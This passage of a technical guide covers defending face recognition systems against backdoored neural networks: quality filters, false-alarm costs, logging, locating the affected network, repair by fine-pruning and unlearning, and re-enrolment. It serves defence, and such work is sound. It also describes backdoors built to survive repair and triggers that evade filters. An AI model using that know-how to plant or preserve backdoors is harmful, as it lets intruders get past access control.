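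The perfect score also doesn't prove that the program removed the trigger, because the program may have changed the image enough to produce the right label with the trigger still in place. On a scale where 0 is black and 1 is full brightness, it could change each pixel by up to 0.55 on PubFig and 0.66 on Labeled Faces in the Wild. Adversarial examples usually need far smaller changes to make a classifier output any chosen label.

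All the recognition tests used closed-set classifiers. The voting stage could also work with an open-set extractor, because it uses only the image. The neutralising stage would need changes, and an operator is better off asking the visitor to take off whatever the models detected. The researchers queried the models through their public web interfaces and interpreted the answers by hand. An operator would need to automate both steps, and either send every visitor's face to outside companies or run its own models.

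### Filtering by image quality

Some systems include a face quality check, which rejects blurred, dark or partly covered faces. Le Roux and colleagues added one called CR-FIQA in front of the liveness check and tested three triggers on a backdoored extractor. At first sight, the filter made things worse:

| Trigger | Survival rate without the quality check | Survival rate with it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise patch | 19.8% | 51.3% |
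| Patterned mask | 19.7% | 45.1% |
| Faint wave over the face | 71.3% | 29.8% |

Adding the quality check can only remove faces, so it can't have raised the patch's survival rate from 19.8% to 51.3%. The rise comes from the liveness check, which accepted 20.5% of faces with a patch in the first experiment and 59.4% in the second. The quality check passed 90.3% of these faces. Even if the liveness check would have rejected every face that the quality check removed, acceptance among the rest would rise only to 20.5/90.3, or 22.7%. Something else must have changed between the two experiments, and the paper doesn't explain what. The two columns are therefore not comparable, and neither the rise for the patch nor the fall for the wave is good evidence of the quality check's effect.

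At least 70% of images with each of the three triggers passed the quality check itself, which is better evidence that the filter is a weak defence. Le Roux and colleagues also doubt that it suits unconstrained systems, where many legitimate users' faces are badly lit or partly covered.

None of these checks has been tested on a full face recognition system against an attacker who designed a trigger to get past it at the camera. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey from September 2025, argues that tests of defences should include triggers that change from one input to the next, and attacks that combine a poisoned model with a change to the input computed during the attack.

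### What false alarms cost

If a system handles 10,000 transactions a day and a check wrongly flags 1% of ordinary faces, staff have to review 100 people every day. At three minutes each, that is five hours of work.

If one intruder a day wore a trigger and the check caught 60% of them, staff would see about 170 false alarms for every real attack they caught. Attacks are presumably far rarer than that, so a reviewer might work for years without seeing one, and few people stay attentive under those conditions.

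Setting the threshold to produce fewer false alarms also makes the check miss more triggered images. With 10,000 people a day and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, staff would review ten people a day, but the pairs of FaceNet and InsightFace missed at least 76% of triggered images. At 5%, the pairs missed 2% to 13%, but staff would have 500 people a day to review. Adding checks also adds false alarms. Three independent checks that each flag 1% of ordinary faces would together flag about 297 people a day.

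Taking a second photograph is a cheaper first step than asking a member of staff to review the image. The system asks the person to remove glasses, hats and anything else removable, then takes another photograph. Many false alarms come from a bad angle or a shadow and should disappear. If a fifth of the people fail again (another invented figure), the daily reviews drop from 100 to 20. An intruder who takes off the trigger no longer matches the accomplice's template. The system should allow only one or two retries, and should keep the first image even if the second one passes.

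The people who remain need a way in that doesn't depend on the extractor, such as a card and a guard who compares the visitor with the photograph on file. A guard is a good check on this attack because a backdoor doesn't affect how a person sees faces, and the intruder usually looks nothing like the accomplice.

False alarms will probably affect some people more than others. If one extractor handles a person's face badly, the two extractors may disagree about that person every morning. The operator should count alarms per person and offer to re-enrol those with the most. It should also check whether the alarms fall mainly on one group, such as people who wear headscarves.

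### What to log

A single image rarely proves an attack, but a series of them might. For each transaction, the operator should record:

- the time, the camera, and the hash of every model in use;
- the position of the face and its landmarks;
- the liveness score, the quality score and the agreement score of the extractor pair;
- the template that matched, the similarity, and the next-best template;
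- the number of tries, the final decision, and the result of any review by staff.

Images and embeddings are more sensitive because they identify people. A reasonable compromise is to keep them for flagged transactions and delete the rest after a short period. Keeping both extractors' embeddings for a few weeks lets the operator look for earlier visitors whose embeddings fell in the same region if someone later discovers a trigger. The people who maintain the models should not be able to edit the log, since one of them may be the attacker.

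### Patterns that warrant an investigation

These patterns follow from how the attacks work. Nobody has been able to test the patterns on real logs, because there is no known attack on a deployed system.

| Pattern | Possible cause | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| The first extractor matches several visitors to one template, but the second gives them clearly different embeddings | All-to-One backdoor in the first extractor | Poor images |
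| An enrolled person matches only when wearing a particular object | An accomplice who enrolled with the trigger | Someone who always wears the same glasses |
| Several flagged images show the same object or marking | A trigger for any of the networks | A new uniform or safety goggles |
| The landmarks jump or tilt while the head stays still | A landmark backdoor in the detector | Motion blur, or a hand in front of the face |
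| The liveness check accepts a face that a depth sensor measures as flat | Backdoored liveness check | A faulty sensor |
| One person enters two distant sites within minutes | Someone else using that person's template | A wrong clock, or twins |

The first pattern deserves a response the same day, even if it involves only two visitors, because it is close to a direct observation of the attack. Only an operator who runs a second extractor and keeps its results can see it.

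The number of alarms per person is much weaker evidence. With 2,000 users, 10,000 transactions a day and a 1% false-alarm rate, the average user sets off 1.5 false alarms in 30 days. If these were random, about 19% of users (some 380 people) would have three or more, but it would be very unlikely for any user to have ten or more. An operator could therefore investigate any user with ten or more alarms, starting with the images, which will usually show a face that one of the extractors handles badly.

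A sudden change in the alarm rate across all users can also signal a problem. If alarms double in the week after a model update, the new model may have a backdoor, but more likely the operator forgot to refit the translator. Every update to either extractor requires a new translator and threshold, which the operator should put in place before comparing alarm rates.

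## Responding when a model is suspected

An odd pattern in the logs, an audit result or a warning from a supplier can give an operator reason to suspect a backdoor. Most suspicions will have an innocent cause, so the response has to be affordable as well as safe. There seems to be no established procedure for face recognition. The order suggested here (save the evidence, switch to a fallback, find the affected network, then repair or replace it) is based on how the attacks work and has not been tried on a real case.

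### The first day

The operator should save the evidence before changing anything, because a restart, an automatic update or a scheduled deletion can destroy it. The essential items are the model files and their hashes, the logs, the flagged images and a full copy of the template database. If possible, the operator should also copy the weights from the running machine's memory, since an intruder may have altered the loaded model without changing the file on disk. The copies should go to someone who doesn't maintain the models.

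The next step is to stop relying on the suspect model. An operator who already runs a second extractor with its own templates can use that one instead. Going back to an earlier version from the same supplier is risky, because it may contain the same backdoor. Switching to a card and PIN is also risky, because an accomplice can lend both to the intruder. A guard comparing faces with photographs would notice the mismatch, but guards are expensive. Checking 25,000 arrivals a day at ten seconds each takes 69 hours of work, or about nine guards on eight-hour shifts. A large site may have to reserve guards for its most sensitive doors.

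### Finding the affected network

The network that gives the wrong answer isn't always the one with the backdoor. These measurements by Le Roux and colleagues come from systems with one backdoored network and two clean ones:

| Backdoored network and trigger | Average landmark error | Triggered faces accepted by liveness check | Strangers matched by extractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector, wave | 125.7 | 97.6% | 98.3% |
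| Detector, patch | 150.2 | 35.2% | 82.4% |
| Liveness check, glasses | 23.8 | 86.6% | 62.5% |
| Extractor, patch | 14.2 | 20.5% | 97.8% |

The extractor matched most of the strangers in all four rows, but it had a backdoor only in the last one. An operator who looked only at false matches would replace the wrong network in the other three cases. The landmark error is a better clue, because it was 13.8 on ordinary faces and about ten times that when the detector had a landmark backdoor.

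Swapping the networks one at a time gives a more direct answer:

1. Run the saved images through the suspect system and confirm that the false matches recur. If they don't, the fault may lie in the camera, the hardware or a tampered video feed.
2. Replace the detector with one from an unrelated source and run the images again. Put the original back, then do the same for the liveness check and the extractor.
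3. Start again with three replacement networks and put the suspect ones back one at a time.

An operator who swaps the extractor to check for a backdoor has to run the enrolment photograph through the new extractor. Otherwise, the new embeddings won't match the stored templates, and the false matches will disappear whether or not the old extractor had a backdoor. If nobody kept the photograph, the operator can compare the suspicious visitors with each other, because an All-to-One backdoor makes them match.

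The third step helps if two networks have backdoors, a case that Le Roux and colleagues left to future work. If either backdoor is enough on its own, no single swap in the second step will stop the attack. Testing every combination of the three suspect networks and their replacements takes only eight runs.

If the false matches continue after all three networks are replaced, the pattern probably works on clean networks, as FIBA does. In that case, the remedy is to control what people wear rather than buy new models.

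### Three ways to repair a network

Fine-tuning is the simplest repair. The defender trains the network a little further on clean images, at a low learning rate, and hopes that it forgets the trigger. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, explained why this can fail. A typical neuron outputs

$$a=\max(0,\;w\cdot x+b)$$

where *x* is its input, *w* its weights and *b* a constant. Training changes *w* only when *a* is above zero. A neuron that responds to the trigger and outputs zero on every clean image therefore keeps its weights, however long the fine-tuning lasts.

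In fine-pruning, the defender runs clean images through the network, ranks the neurons in a late layer by average output, and deletes them from the quietest upwards until accuracy starts to fall. Fine-tuning then recovers the lost accuracy. In three test networks, the backdoor stopped working only after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons were gone. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell when the backdoor has stopped working, so has to use the drop in accuracy as the signal to stop deleting. An attacker who expects pruning can make the backdoor share neurons with ordinary recognition. When this was done to the face network, pruning alone pushed accuracy below 23% before the backdoor weakened, but adding fine-tuning removed the backdoor.

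Unlearning a backdoor requires its trigger, which the defender can take from a flagged image or reconstruct through trigger inversion. The defender pastes the trigger onto clean images, keeps the correct labels, and trains the network to ignore it. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) did this with reconstructed triggers on a model that links images with captions, and brought the attack success rate below 10%.

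An open-set extractor has no labels for new people, but its own embeddings of clean faces could take their place. The defender would keep a frozen copy *f*<sub>0</sub> of the suspect extractor and train *f* to minimise

$$\sum_x\Bigl[1-\cos\bigl(f(x\oplus p),f_0(x)\bigr)\Bigr]+\sum_x\Bigl[1-\cos\bigl(f(x),f_0(x)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

where *x* ⊕ *p* is a face with the trigger pasted on. The first sum teaches the network to see the face behind the trigger. The second keeps ordinary embeddings where they were, so that stored templates stay valid. This is a suggestion, with no test behind it. The closest attempt, by Chen, Shen and colleagues against FIBA patterns, ruined ordinary accuracy, though a planted response may be easier to remove than a weakness that clean extractors share.

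Detectors need their own version of adversarial fine-tuning. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes one that raises the score of the correct class and lowers the scores of competing classes. It does this only for boxes that match the attacked object, because averaging over all the boxes in an image would dilute the correction. The method doesn't address shifted landmarks, because landmarks are positions and have no class scores.

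### How well repair has worked on faces

Liu and colleagues trained a network to recognise 1,283 people from 100 images each, with a pair of sunglasses as the backdoor trigger. Fine-tuning and fine-pruning both cut the attack success rate from 100% to 0%, and accuracy stayed at 97.8%. Fine-tuning did much worse on their other networks, leaving a speech backdoor working 43.5% of the time and a traffic-sign backdoor 92.1%, compared with 2% and 28.8% after fine-pruning.

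*A general approach to enhance the survivability of backdoor attacks* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared a simple backdoor with one built to survive repair, on a network that recognises 500 people. The last column is a score explained below.

| Backdoor | Repair | Attack success before | After | Accuracy before | After | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Fine-pruning | 83% | 11% | 92% | 90% | 0.85 |
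| Simple | Fine-tuning | 83% | 3% | 92% | 95% | 0.995 |
| Built to survive | Fine-pruning | 88% | 76% | 92% | 89% | 0.13 |
| Built to survive | Fine-tuning | 88% | 41% | 92% | 93% | 0.54 |

Even the good results leave a door vulnerable to repeated attempts. If an intruder gets three independent tries, an 11% success rate per try gives a 30% chance of getting in, and a 41% rate gives a 79% chance.

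The test also favours the defender. The dataset has only 14 images per person, ten for training and four for testing. A network that has seen so few examples of each person forgets easily when training continues, which is how Zhao and colleagues explain why both repairs worked so well on the simple backdoor. An extractor trained on millions of faces may have seen the trigger thousands of times and could retain it much longer.

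Results for simple backdoors vary widely, even on one standard dataset of small images. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) reports that fine-pruning lowered the average success rate of six backdoors from 99.7% to 19.6%. Five fell to 14% or less, but the sixth, a plain patch, stayed at 100%.

An earlier method for faces works on the training data, so it can help only a developer who is willing to retrain. Zelenkova, Swallow and colleagues (2022), in *Resurrecting Trust in Facial Recognition*, trained a network to recognise poisoned images and added random noise to whatever it flagged, to hide the trigger while leaving enough of the face to learn from. They tested the method on a network design chosen because it was easy to backdoor. The attack success rate was at most 20%, and accuracy fell by at most 2.4%. Discarding the flagged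 images is simpler if the developer has plenty of others.

As of 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of removing a planted backdoor from a finished open-set extractor. The closed-set results may not carry over. In *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems*, Voth, Dane and colleagues (2025) found that closed-set attacks did poorly on complex open-set tasks, and designed a training loss to plant backdoors in open-set systems. Le Roux and colleagues later did so with poisoned data alone.

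The closest evidence that fine-tuning could remove a backdoor is that extractors stopped responding to a trigger during Early Identity Pruning. Those extractors were at the start of training, however, when weights change quickly. Fine-tuning a finished extractor changes its weights much less.

### Why nobody can certify a repair

Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a trojan without harming normal performance is an unsolved problem, and that a defender can't be certain a repaired model is clean. Their programme, TrojAI, scored repairs by fidelity:

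$$F=\frac{S_{\text{before}}-S_{\text{after}}}{S_{\text{before}}}\times\frac{A_{\text{after}}}{A_{\text{before}}}$$

*S* is the attack success rate and *A* is the accuracy on ordinary inputs. For the simple backdoor after fine-pruning, this gives (83 − 11)/83 × 90/92, or 0.85. The score is useful for comparing methods but too lenient as a pass mark. Fine-tuning scored 0.995 in the table, partly because accuracy rose, even though the trigger still worked 3% of the time. Calculating the score also requires the trigger, so it can't measure the effect of a second trigger that nobody has found.

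On TrojAI's street-sign classifiers, the trigger still worked 24% of the time after simple pruning, and clean models pruned the same way were only 51% accurate. Repairing a model on suspicion alone can therefore seriously damage a clean one. The best method left the trigger working 7% of the time. It corrects the network's internal signals as the network runs, and it had to be trained on a collection of models with known backdoors.

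Replacement is the better choice for an operator who can get a model from an unrelated source. Replacing the detector or the liveness check is also fairly easy because the templates can usually stay, though a new detector may align faces slightly differently, so the operator should check the false rejection rate. Repairing the extractor instead may not avoid re-enrolment, which is the main reason to prefer repair, because fine-tuning moves the embeddings and the templates may then need recomputing.

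### Replacing the extractor at a site with 50,000 people

A new extractor can't use the old one's templates, so the operator has to run each stored enrolment photograph through the new one or ask people to enrol again.

Operators have to find the templates made with the trigger before recomputing the stored templates with a clean extractor. Recomputing would often make them harmless, but if the trigger also works on clean extractors, recomputing from a photograph that contains it would carry the attack into the new system. It would also erase the evidence of who the accomplice was.

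Suppose the site still has photographs of 45,000 people but deleted those of the other 5,000 for privacy reasons. The rates and times below are invented, except for the 3.7%.

1. The operator searches all 50,000 old templates for the suspected trigger, by comparing them with photographs of 100 strangers edited to include it. These 5 million comparisons take little computing.
2. The search flags 30 people, all with photographs on file. Staff suspend their templates, keep the photographs as evidence, and call them in.
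3. The new extractor processes the other 44,970 photographs. At 0.05 seconds each, that takes under 40 minutes.
4. The 5,000 people without photographs and the 30 flagged ones enrol in person, under supervision. At four minutes each this is 335 hours of work, or 16 days with three desks open seven hours a day.
5. If 3.7% of people fail to match their new template, the rate Le Roux and colleagues measured for a clean MobileFaceNet in a full system, about 1,700 will need help at their first visit. Old photographs would raise that number.

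Without any stored photographs, the same three desks would need 159 working days. An encrypted, offline copy of the enrolment photographs is therefore a valuable precaution, but anyone who stole it would have everyone's photograph. An operator who doesn't want that risk should budget for more desks.

### Tests before the system returns to service

A repaired model should pass every test that a new one does, plus the last one on this list:

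- **Origin.** The signature is valid, and the model shares no starting weights or unverified training data with the suspect one.
- **Ordinary performance.** The operator sets a new match threshold on images from its own cameras, then measures false acceptances and false rejections on other images. The old threshold doesn't carry over.
- **The known trigger.** People wear the real object in front of the camera on several days, and staff also test digital copies at other sizes, positions and strengths. Strangers wearing it should match no more often than they do on clean models of the same design.
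- **Unknown triggers.** The full audit runs again, planted backdoors included.
- **The whole system.** The saved images from the incident go through all the networks together and produce no false matches.
- **Templates.** Every active template comes from the new model, and none comes from a photograph under investigation.
- **A trial of the repair.** The defender plants a similar backdoor in a clean copy of the model, repairs it the same way, and checks that the trigger stops working.

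If a trigger fails in all of *n* independent test attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After 30 failures and no successes, the rate could still be 10%, and it takes about 3,000 to show that the rate is below one in 1,000. Comparing 100 people wearing the trigger with each other gives 4,950 pairs, but these provide less evidence than 4,950 independent attempts because the same people appear in many of them.

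For the first few weeks, the operator should run the new extractor beside a second one and keep the guards at the most sensitive doors.
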